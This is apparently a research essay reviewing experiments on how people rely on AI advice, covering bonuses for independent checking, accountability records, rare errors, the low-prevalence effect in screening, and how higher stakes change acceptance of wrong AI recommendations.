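Suppose she earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and regards the effort of solving a problem as worth 1.2 pence. The last term is then 0.2, so if she would be right 80% of the time, she accepts any AI that is right at least 60% of the time. She will therefore accept some AIs that she knows are less accurate than she is, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to her. Like the claims reviewer who leaves files unopened, she relies on the AI more than her employer would want, but her choice is sensible given her own incentives.

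A bonus $\theta$ for solving a problem correctly without the AI changes the condition to

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H + \frac{\theta P_H - \lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

The distortion disappears when $\theta = \lambda / P_H$, which in this example is 1.5 pence. She wins the bonus 80% of the time, so on average it pays her exactly 1.2 pence for her effort. A larger bonus would make her reject the AI even when it was better than she was. The right bonus therefore depends on how tiring she finds the work and how good she is at it, and an employer can't observe either very well.

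In the experiment, participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, then chose to accept the answer or solve the problem themselves. A third of them earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. Another third earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had solved the problem themselves. The rest earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had solved the problem themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The most anyone could earn was the same in all three groups.

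| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of answers that people accepted outright, but much of this reduction didn't reflect real checking. With a bonus on every image, people chose "solve" and then gave the AI's answer in 45% of cases. Some had doubtless reached the same answer independently, as people without a bonus sometimes did. Others told the researchers that they chose "solve" when they already agreed with the AI, to collect the money. The contracting paradox arises because employers can't see whether a worker has checked, and here the researchers paid people for clicking "solve"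 as a proxy for checking. A company that counted those clicks would conclude that over-trust had almost vanished, even though accuracy had slightly fallen.

The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that humans tended to get right and the AI tended to get wrong, while a bonus on every image lowered it to 48.2%. Employers most need people to think for themselves in these cases. But the targeted bonus also made people less likely to accept the AI's answers on images where the AI was more accurate than humans. They accepted 52% of those answers, compared with 73% without a bonus. Their accuracy on these images still rose from 81.4% to 87.1%, perhaps because many of them submitted the AI's answer as their own solution.

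The evidence that the bonuses changed what people clicked is much stronger than the evidence that they changed accuracy. Overall accuracy was one percentage point higher with the targeted bonus, about a tenth of the usual variation between participants. With 60 people in each group, that difference would ordinarily produce a test statistic of about 0.5, and statistical significance requires about 2. *When Thinking Pays Off* reports a value of about 5. Its analysis gives more weight to people who completed more images and appears to count those weights as extra participants. By the ordinary calculation, even the 7-point gain on the images where humans did better could be due to chance, but the fall in outright acceptance could not.

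The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly by making the task more mentally demanding. Multiplying images completed by accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with a bonus on every image. An employer with a long queue, where errors do little harm, might prefer the bonus on every image even though people gamed it. An employer that makes decisions about cancer scans would care more about accuracy, but would first want evidence that the targeted bonus really improves it.

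A bonus tied to low confidence also can't help with the AI's confident mistakes, because it pays nothing for checking confident answers. Participants still accepted 45% of the AI's answers outright on the images that carried no bonus.

### What the worker has to answer for

Accountability can reduce automation bias, but it doesn't do so reliably, and the effect depends on what people have to justify. The classic test is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some people doing a computerised task with an automated aid that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. In the earlier experiment with professional pilots, imposed accountability had made no significant difference.

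In a hospital, accountability often takes the form of a record. Michael Bernstein, who later ran the mock-jury studies, and his colleagues tested the effect of such a record in *Can Incorrect Artificial Intelligence (AI) Results Impact Radiologists, and If So, What Can We Do About It?* (2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In three sessions they saw what they believed were an AI's results, which the researchers had made wrong for 12 patients (eight false alarms and four missed abnormalities). The researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would be deleted in one of these three sessions and kept in the other two.

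| Radiologists' errors on the cases the AI got wrong | No AI | AI result to be deleted | AI result to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary follow-up when the AI raised a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| No follow-up when the AI missed an abnormality | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Keeping the AI's results made the radiologists somewhat more likely to agree with its false alarms. This fits the override condition, because a saved alarm is evidence against a doctor who wrongly dismissed it. But the difference is only about three readings out of 48, and the difference for missed abnormalities is based on just 24 readings. The AI's wrong results caused far more errors than keeping them did. Even when the radiologists expected the results to be deleted, they missed ten times as many of those abnormalities as they had without AI. Deleting the results would solve only a small part of the problem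 and would destroy evidence that an injured patient might need.

A record can also make people rely on the AI less. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would help decide whether they received more work. When the evaluator could see how much they had relied on the AI, workers followed it less often and their accuracy fell. They did this even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI. Telling the evaluator about their strong work history did not solve the problem. The workers feared that relying heavily on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

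When someone could later see the AI's advice, the radiologists agreed with it more often and Almog's workers agreed with it less often. The two models of blame predict this difference, since McLaughlin and Spiess's fits doctors who might be sued and Weitzner's fits workers who hope to be rehired. Both groups could protect themselves by changing how often they agreed with the AI, without looking more carefully at the images.

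Accountability for accuracy is the better choice where an employer can use it, but someone has to find out which decisions were right. Skitka and her colleagues designed the events in their task, so they knew the correct response to each. An insurer rarely finds out that a claim it held was honest. If it judges reviewers by the errors that come to light, they could protect themselves by holding more claims without opening any more files.

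## Experiments on how rare errors change acceptance

Rare errors can affect people in two opposite ways. A long run of correct outputs may make people watch less closely, so they are more likely to miss the next error. But once they notice an error, they may reject the system even if it is still more accurate than they are. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, saw signs of both effects within 40 minutes. Seventy-three people monitored three automated search feeds that made only two errors, one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34% correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. Trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who didn't, presumably because an overlooked failure looks like a success. Everyone monitored the same near-perfect system, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught more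 failures if failures had been common.

### How little a worker can learn from experience

The checking condition treats the AI's error rate as something the worker knows. If nobody tells her, she has to learn it from the errors she meets, and a good AI gives her very few. Suppose the claims reviewer's AI is wrong on 0.5% of claims and she signs 50 claims a week. One error reaches her every four weeks on average. The chance that her first $n$ claims contain no error at all is

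$$(1-0.005)^n,$$

which is about 61% for the first 100. After two weeks, most reviewers in her position would have seen a perfect AI, even if they had opened every file and recognised every mistake.

That clean record is very weak evidence about the AI's error rate. An AI that was wrong on only 0.1% of claims would produce 100 correct outputs in a row about 90% of the time, only one and a half times as often as an AI that was wrong on 0.5%. She would need about 600 correct outputs in a row, or twelve weeks of checking everything, before she could reasonably rule out an error rate of 0.5%. Some of her colleagues will instead overestimate the error rate. About 22% of reviewers would find an error in their first week, and they would have seen an error rate of at least 2%, four times the true figure.

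Checking less makes learning slower still. If the reviewer opens one file in ten and catches 80% of the errors in them, she finds an error about once a year, so the AI could get considerably worse before she noticed.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment is the best-known test of whether a better AI makes people careless. It tests a model in which a recruiter decides whether to interview a candidate. She can rely on the AI's signal or spend effort $C$ to investigate, which always reveals the right answer. If a correct decision is worth 1 to her, she investigates if the signal leaves her less than $1-C$ sure.

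With $C$ at 0.1 and equal numbers of good and bad candidates, the recruiter investigates 80% of applications if the AI alone would be right 75% of the time, and 1% of her decisions are wrong. If the AI is right 87.5% of the time, she investigates 41%, and 1.6% of her decisions are wrong. At 97%, she investigates about 10%, but only 0.7% of her decisions are wrong because the AI makes so few mistakes. Joint accuracy falls and then rises as the AI improves. The recruiter is better off with each improvement because the effort she saves outweighs any accuracy she loses.

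Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to \$20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested applicants' numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked with either no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was and received feedback on the first 12 applications, which didn't count.

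The results below cover the remaining 32 applications. Each figure for an AI group is the average without AI plus the estimated effect of that AI.

| | No AI | Bad AI (75%) | Good AI (85%) | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks to reveal information | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
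| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the bad AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the good AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They didn't click significantly more often, so they may have thought longer about the same information.

The evidence that they made better decisions is much weaker. They were right one percentage point more often, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The claim that they decided better depends on the second accuracy measure, which also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision. On that measure, the difference is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 retelling by the HBS AI Institute, calls the results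 "clear and striking" without mentioning these limitations.

The figures for how often recruiters followed the AI are also puzzling. If "followed" means that the recruiter's decision matched the AI's, recruiters with the bad AI must have rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations to reach 75.4% accuracy. That is hard to believe, because recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI.

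*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) points out that the good AI would have been right about 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. On interview decisions, their main problem was overriding the AI too often or on the wrong applications. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost always right rejected about 15% of its recommendations, all of which were correct. Dell'Acqua's model can't produce this kind of loss because it assumes that a recruiter who investigates is never wrong.

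Collins expects the effect on time to replicate but doubts that the effect on accuracy will. He also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as percentages. In them, the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording could have influenced the recruiters.

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the most direct later test, supports the effect on effort but finds it less harmful. In it, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it even odds. If the lost effort outweighed the value of better information, hiding some of the AI's estimates would have improved accuracy. The experiment found no sign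 of this, and Agarwal and colleagues explicitly contrast their result with Dell'Acqua's. Their participants, like the recruiters, would have done better by following the AI when it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own knowledge.

Dell'Acqua gave some people a better AI than others, while Agarwal and colleagues varied the confidence of a single AI from one statement to the next. Neither experiment tested rare errors. The good AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment would have made about five mistakes in the 32 applications that counted, and the bad one about eight.

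### Searching for what seldom appears

The targets in visual search research are closer in frequency to a good AI's errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Cancers are even rarer in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts them at three or four per thousand women screened in North America.

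Professionals make the same mistake. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that when 1% of cases had cancer, breast-screening readers missed cancers that they found when half of the cases had it. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the misses, because the readers believed they were doing their real job in the low-prevalence condition but knew they were in a laboratory in the high-prevalence one.

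*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from non-targets did not reliably change, but people wanted much more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. This may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a common sign that studies with weaker results went unpublished.

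When a reviewer checks an AI's work, the AI's mistakes are the rare targets. If the same effect applies, she will miss a larger share of them even in the files she opens, because she will want stronger evidence before calling the AI wrong. The checking models use a catch rate of 80%, however rare errors are. If rarity reduced that rate to 60%, the personal stake needed to make her check at an error rate of 0.1% would rise from \$2,500 to about \$3,300.

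Feedback can make the shift worse. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. When people sort items without feedback, they sometimes shift the other way and start to include borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer. A reviewer who never learns how her claims turned out might similarly begin to see errors in sound predictions, although experiments on visual search have not reliably found this.

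Yin and colleagues proposed planting errors to address the problem of pay, and doing so would also make errors less rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets during the long stretches that followed. But according to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting such test cases "Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening", in which two people read each image. The share of cases with planted errors may also matter. Planting errors in 2% of claims could give the reviewer a good reason to open every file, but most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets on 2% to 5% of trials, and people still missed them.

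### Rare targets with an AI's help

An AI that points out rare targets can reduce the low-prevalence effect when it is right, but people then miss more of the targets it overlooks. In four experiments in *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 students each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. A simulated computer aid gave them messages that were right two-thirds of the time. The students relied on the aid too much, missing more cancers when it failed to flag them and raising more false alarms when it flagged healthy images.

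The aid's overall accuracy was 67%, but its alarms were wrong far more often than its all-clears. It flagged 110 images, of which 90 were healthy, so 82% of its alarms were wrong. It left 190 images unflagged, of which 10 contained a cancer, so only about 5% of its all-clears were wrong. When targets are rare, most of an aid's alarms can be false, while the targets it misses are hard to find among the correct all-clears. A worker can therefore learn from experience to distrust the alarms without learning how reliable the all-clears are.

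Patterson and Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers when the aid gave a definite warning ("Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely") and showed no message otherwise. An explicit all-clear may lead people to stop looking. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people missed fewer cancers, without more false alarms, when they searched each image before seeing the computer's marks.

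Radiologists sometimes rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. According to Iversen (2025), in *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases*, radiologists in a Stockholm trial with about 55,000 women were less likely to call a woman back if only the AI had flagged her scan. These results conflict with Patterson and Kunar's only if people trust an AI's alarms and all-clears equally. The same radiologist could discount the alarms and still search less carefully when the AI flags nothing.

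Fewer studies have tested text and other documents, and they point towards too much acceptance. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that people with AI assistance had no measurable advantage in verifying published research and detected fewer major errors. PsyPost describes an experiment in which teachers reviewed a suggested grade for a student's work. When the suggested grade was too harsh, the teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct grade if the suggestion came from an AI than if it came from a colleague. Neither study compared rare errors with common ones.

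### After someone notices an error

The idea that seeing an algorithm make a mistake turns people against it goes back to forecasting experiments published by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* discusses one proposed explanation, that people expect automation to be flawless and so count any error heavily against it. If so, the first error from a very good AI could reduce acceptance more than the tenth error from a mediocre one, because it is more surprising.

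*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested a version of this idea in a preregistered experiment with 577 people. Participants saw an AI generate diagrams with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, since they are more surprising. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This counts somewhat against surprise as the explanation. However, even the lowest error rate was 20 times that of the claims reviewer's AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to an error after months in which the AI seemed perfect.

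People react this way partly because the AI's errors hurt their own results. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that when people followed an AI and did worse than they would have done alone, they relied on it less in later tasks, and their own performance suffered. Their trust grew over time if they saw the AI perform accurately.

Most of the newer evidence on how long the loss of trust lasts comes from robot experiments that measure trust with ratings. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot delivered materials successfully and dropped to 57.0 when it failed. An apology with a sad face brought trust back to 65.6, about where it had started. A second failure, on a different task, lowered trust by about 20 points again, and it then rose by only a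 third of that amount.

*When Robots Say No* (2025), with 38 participants, found that trust had almost fully recovered by the end of the experiment if the robot explained itself, but only partly if it didn't. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a robot that helped with bathing fell when it first made errors, then returned nearly to its starting level even though it kept making them. The researchers could not say why, but suggested that people may have seen the errors as minor.

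These recoveries happened within a single experiment, while the claims reviewer encounters an error about once every four weeks. If her trust recovered as quickly as it did in the robot studies, she would accept predictions by default for most of each month and become suspicious only briefly after each error she noticed. If it didn't recover, one early error could make her override a very accurate AI for months. Ratings of a robot don't show which is more likely, because they measure trust and not reliance.

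### Varying both how rare and how costly errors are

None of these experiments varied both the frequency and the severity of errors and then measured whether people accepted the AI's outputs. The closest is *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), in which participants rated an AI that detects people near railway tracks. They rated it lower when it missed a person in more of the images in a sequence, and when the person it missed was in danger. But they rated the AI after seeing its mistakes and did not have to decide whether to rely on it or put effort into checking it, so the ratings can't show whether the possibility of a serious error keeps people alert when errors almost never happen.

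One practical obstacle is the number of decisions such an experiment would need. At an error rate of 0.5%, researchers must collect about 200 decisions per error. To see how people handle 150 minor errors and 150 serious ones, they would need 60,000 decisions, more than the 45,030 that Agarwal and colleagues collected from 1,501 fact-checkers. Sibley and colleagues' approach, a 40-minute session with one or two failures, needs far less data per failure, and researchers could repeat it with different stakes. However, 40 minutes is a short time to get used to a system that hardly ever fails.

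## Experiments on the severity of harm

Severity is easier to study than rarity because researchers can raise the stakes by changing a story or a bonus, but their results conflict. In two experiments at a German university, people were less willing to use an algorithm when more was at stake. In another experiment, people with more at stake accepted more of an AI's wrong advice.

### Choosing an algorithm for grave and trivial tasks

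In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 students to imagine running a business that offers a service. Each student saw one of six services and decided whether a specialised algorithm or human experts should provide it. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. A card drawn from a pack with the same odds determined whether the service succeeded, and students earned an extra €4 if it did. Choosing the experts therefore cost them 40 cents on average.

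Three of the services could do serious damage: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. Students rated the first three as more serious, with an average of 9.0 out of 10 compared with 6.5 for the others.

Filiz and colleagues found that only 50.7% of participants chose the algorithm for the serious tasks, compared with 70.8% for the trivial ones (p = 0.014). They had expected people to think harder about the serious tasks and so choose the algorithm, which was the better option, more often. They call the result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people reject the better option where failure would do the most damage.

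But a self-driving car and a weather forecast differ in many ways besides the harm they can do. Students who had relied on computer forecasts all their lives may not have believed that a self-driving car was safer than a chauffeur, whatever the instructions said. Filiz and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by sorting the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Only the split by severity produced a difference significant at the 5% level, but a split by how widely people already use the technology came close (p = 0.056). Any of the ten splits can be turned into any other by exchanging one service between the groups, so six services are too few to separate the effect of severity from that of familiarity with the technology.

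A second analysis used each student's own rating of seriousness. For each extra point, students were 3.9 percentage points less likely to choose the algorithm. This analysis has the same weakness, because the students who gave high ratings were mostly the ones who had seen the cars, scans and criminal cases.

Earlier work was also divided. Filiz and colleagues report that *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) varied how badly an algorithm's mistake affected someone, for example by wrongly denying them a job contract or a loan, and found no effect on aversion. Participants had no money at stake and were not told that the algorithm was the more reliable option.

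### The same decision with different consequences

Critics at two conferences and in peer review raised the problem with the six services, and Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) accept the criticism in *When it really matters*. Their follow-up, published as *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026), describes one business decision and varies only its consequences.

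In this experiment, 150 students imagined they were managers at a large company. They could base a complex decision on the advice of a respected management consultant, who was right 60% of the time, or of a computer program, which was right 70% of the time. Half read that the decision would barely affect the company's profits, and the other half that a bad decision would threaten its existence. Every student earned €1 if the decision succeeded, regardless of the stakes for the company.

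| Share choosing the consultant | Minor consequences | Company's survival at stake |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 students | 17.3% | 30.7% |
| 99 business students | 11.5% | 36.2% |
| 51 other students | 30.4% | 21.4% |

The overall difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 27 percentage points. Filiz and colleagues base their conclusion partly on the business students, whose result is much clearer (p = 0.008), and suggest that these students were more familiar with such decisions. They don't report the other students separately, but we can calculate their results by subtracting the business students from the total. The last row of the table shows that the difference is reversed among these other students, so the overall difference came entirely from the business students.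 The reversal may be chance, because only 13 of the other students chose the consultant.

The follow-up isolates severity better than the first experiment, but its statistical evidence is weaker. It also does not explain why anyone would prefer the consultant. A manager whose decision might ruin the company could want an adviser she can question, or one who can share the responsibility.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment with a large European savings bank, whose customers received advice on real investments either from an AI alone or from a banker who worked with the AI and had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the banker's advice, especially for riskier investments. Giving the banker the final say did not reduce the quality of the advice, so these customers didn't have to accept worse advice, unlike the students who chose the consultant. But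 the customers were deciding about their own money, so we can't tell from their choices how an employee would treat a prediction about somebody else.

### More time and more wrong answers

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, studied people who already had an AI's advice. Participants checked images of "Blockies", imaginary creatures made of eight blocks, for an invented bone disease. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of a set of symptoms. Participants first diagnosed 40 creatures alone, then diagnosed the same 40 in a different order with an AI's recommendations. The AI was right about 28 creatures and wrong about 12.

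Johnson raised the stakes in two ways at once:

| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment and an on-screen warning |
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy at which the bonus reached zero | 60% | 75% |

A participant who accepted every recommendation would be right 70% of the time, earning about two-thirds of the small bonus but none of the large one. The raised-stakes group therefore had a stronger financial reason to look for the AI's errors. They had also seen the AI make errors in a practice round. Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50 in the end.

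The raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis, by a little under half a standard deviation. But they misdiagnosed more of the 12 cases where the AI was wrong, and were no more accurate overall. In terms of the checking condition, higher stakes increased effort but not the chance that the effort would find an error.

The effect on wrong advice was small to medium (r = 0.27). Johnson also used a stricter measure, limited to cases where a participant's first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong. The typical low-stakes participant kept the right answer in 42% of these cases, compared with 33% for the typical raised-stakes participant. A randomly chosen low-stakes participant would do better than a randomly chosen raised-stakes participant about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

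Only 52 people remained in the analysis, 24 with low stakes and 28 with raised stakes. In a sample of that size, an effect of 0.27 is barely distinguishable from chance. It is also unclear whether participants felt the difference in stakes. The typical participant in both groups gave the highest possible rating when asked how important the task was. They may all have taken the task very seriously, or the story about a deadly disease may have made little impression.

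In the published estimates, people in the low-stakes group who took longer were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis when the AI disagreed. In the raised-stakes group, that advantage disappeared, but extra time didn't make people noticeably worse. Johnson's summary makes a stronger claim than these estimates support, that people with raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought.

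An earlier paper with the same main title, *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), points mildly in the opposite direction. In its experiment, 85 crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict, which was wrong for about half of the reviews. Some received fixed pay. Others could lose 80 cents of a \$2 bonus for each mistake on "high-stakes" reviews and 10 cents of a \$1 bonus for each mistake on "low-stakes" ones.

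On the low-stakes reviews, people resisted wrong advice less well than those on fixed pay with no bonus. On the high-stakes reviews, they resisted it about equally well and were more willing to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. These effects were tiny, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and accuracy was 48% to 49%, no better than chance. In a second experiment with 76 people, where the AI also highlighted the words its answer was based on, the benefits of higher stakes largely disappeared.

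### Stakes and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A worker who doubts a prediction can sometimes say that she can't tell and pass the case on, instead of following or overriding the prediction. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this.

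All participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. If the AI had been reliable, it would often have been sensible for participants to replace "I don't know" with its answer.

In the first two experiments, which had no stakes, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. With AI available, they declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The figures below are shares of all questions.

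| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declined to answer** | | | | |
| Study 2 (812 people) | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| **Answered correctly** | | | | |
| Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

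Stakes did not restore the willingness of people with AI to say "I don't know". In Study 2, which announced the payment rule only once, stakes had no significant effect on that willingness. In Studies 3 and 4, which repeated the rule with every question, stakes led people with AI to decline to answer somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without AI. None of the three studies supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining to answer.

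Stakes reduced the loss of accuracy from AI access in Studies 3 and 4. In Study 4, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points without stakes and by 13 with them. In Study 3, the loss shrank from 17 points to 11. In Study 2, stakes improved accuracy by similar amounts for people with and without AI. Stakes significantly improved accuracy among people with AI in all three studies, though the analyses of accuracy were exploratory.

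Even with money at stake, people answered far too often. Under this payment rule, people can expect to gain money by answering only if they are more than 50% likely to be right. The averages in Study 4 imply that a person would lose about 39 cents over the six questions with AI and about 4 cents without it. Misplaced confidence may be part of the reason. In Study 2, people with no money at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

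Because the AI was nearly always wrong, these experiments can't distinguish careful checking from general distrust. Participants who ignored the AI altogether would have done well, but a claims reviewer would do badly by ignoring an AI that is right on 99.5% of claims.

### Choosing and checking

Filiz and Johnson may have reached conflicting results because they measured different behaviours. Filiz's students chose between two advisers before either had given any advice. Johnson's participants saw a recommendation on the screen and had to notice that it didn't fit the image. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* similarly distinguishes between delegating a task to an automated system, accepting its recommendation and not intervening.

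A person could refuse to let an algorithm handle a grave decision and still accept its answer once she has seen it. She can reject the algorithm in advance just because she prefers somebody else, but to reject a particular answer she has to find something wrong with it or trust her own judgement more, which may be hard when a mistake could be serious. The experiments also count different errors. Filiz's algorithm was always the better choice, so the students could err only by using it too little, while people could err on Johnson's 12 wrong recommendations only by accepting them.

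The film experiments suggest that this does not explain the whole conflict. If it did, higher stakes should make people less willing to choose an AI but no better at rejecting its errors. In Studies 2 and 3, participants decided for each question whether to ask the AI, and those with money at stake asked less often, as predicted (4.9 times versus 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 versus 5.3 in Study 3). In Study 4, however, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so participants could not avoid it. People with stakes still gave twice as many correct answers as people without them, which means that they were better at rejecting wrong advice they had already seen.

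| | What people decided | Who would bear the harm | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filiz and colleagues, six services | Algorithm or experts | Customers (imagined) | Chose the algorithm less |
| Filiz and colleagues, follow-up | Algorithm or consultant | Employer (imagined) | Chose the algorithm less, borderline result |
| Johnson | Whether to accept a diagnosis | Patients (imagined) and own bonus | Accepted more wrong advice |
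| Haduong and Smith | Whether to accept a verdict | Own bonus | Resisted wrong advice slightly better than at low stakes |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2 and 3 | Whether to ask the AI, then what to answer | Own pay | Asked less and answered more accurately |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4 | What to answer with advice on the screen | Own pay | Answered more accurately |

The distinction can therefore explain why Filiz's results differ from Johnson's, but not why Johnson's differ from those of Marcoccia and colleagues. Johnson suggests that people deferred under pressure because the images were hard and they couldn't verify their own judgement. The hotel reviews count against this, since people found them even harder, yet higher stakes did not make them defer more. The form of the bonus may matter more. Marcoccia's participants gained or lost money on each answer, while Johnson's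 had to reach an overall target, which Johnson notes made the stakes of any single decision less clear.

Chance is another plausible explanation. Study 4 alone had 16 times as many participants as Johnson's experiment, so its result is more reliable, but it used an AI that hardly anyone would knowingly use. There is no good evidence yet on whether severe harm makes people catch more of the errors made by an AI that is usually right.

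The claims reviewer mostly checks the AI's predictions. Her company chose the AI, and its prediction is on her screen before she opens the file. The Filiz experiments are more relevant to the manager who decides whether to buy the AI or which claims to send through it. That manager might not use the AI for the largest claims even if it handled them better than people, while the reviewers kept accepting its predictions for the rest.

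### Whose loss it is

A wrong decision can severely harm the people it affects, the employer or the worker. Most of the experiments that showed an effect on checking varied only the worker's own pay, and by small amounts. Taking away 10 cents per mistake can show whether a personal stake changes workers' behaviour, but it reveals little about how they would act if a mistake could mean missing a cancer. Johnson described a deadly disease but raised the bonus at the same time, so the experiment can't separate concern for patients from concern about money.

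Of these experiments, only the Filiz follow-up varied the employer's loss while keeping the worker's pay the same. In the checking models, workers check too little because they have less at stake than their employer. A participant who cared only about her own €1 would have ignored the threat to the company. If the result is real, some people respond to their employer's loss even when they don't share it. But the students had no employer, and responding to the threat took them a single click rather than ten minutes of checking a file.

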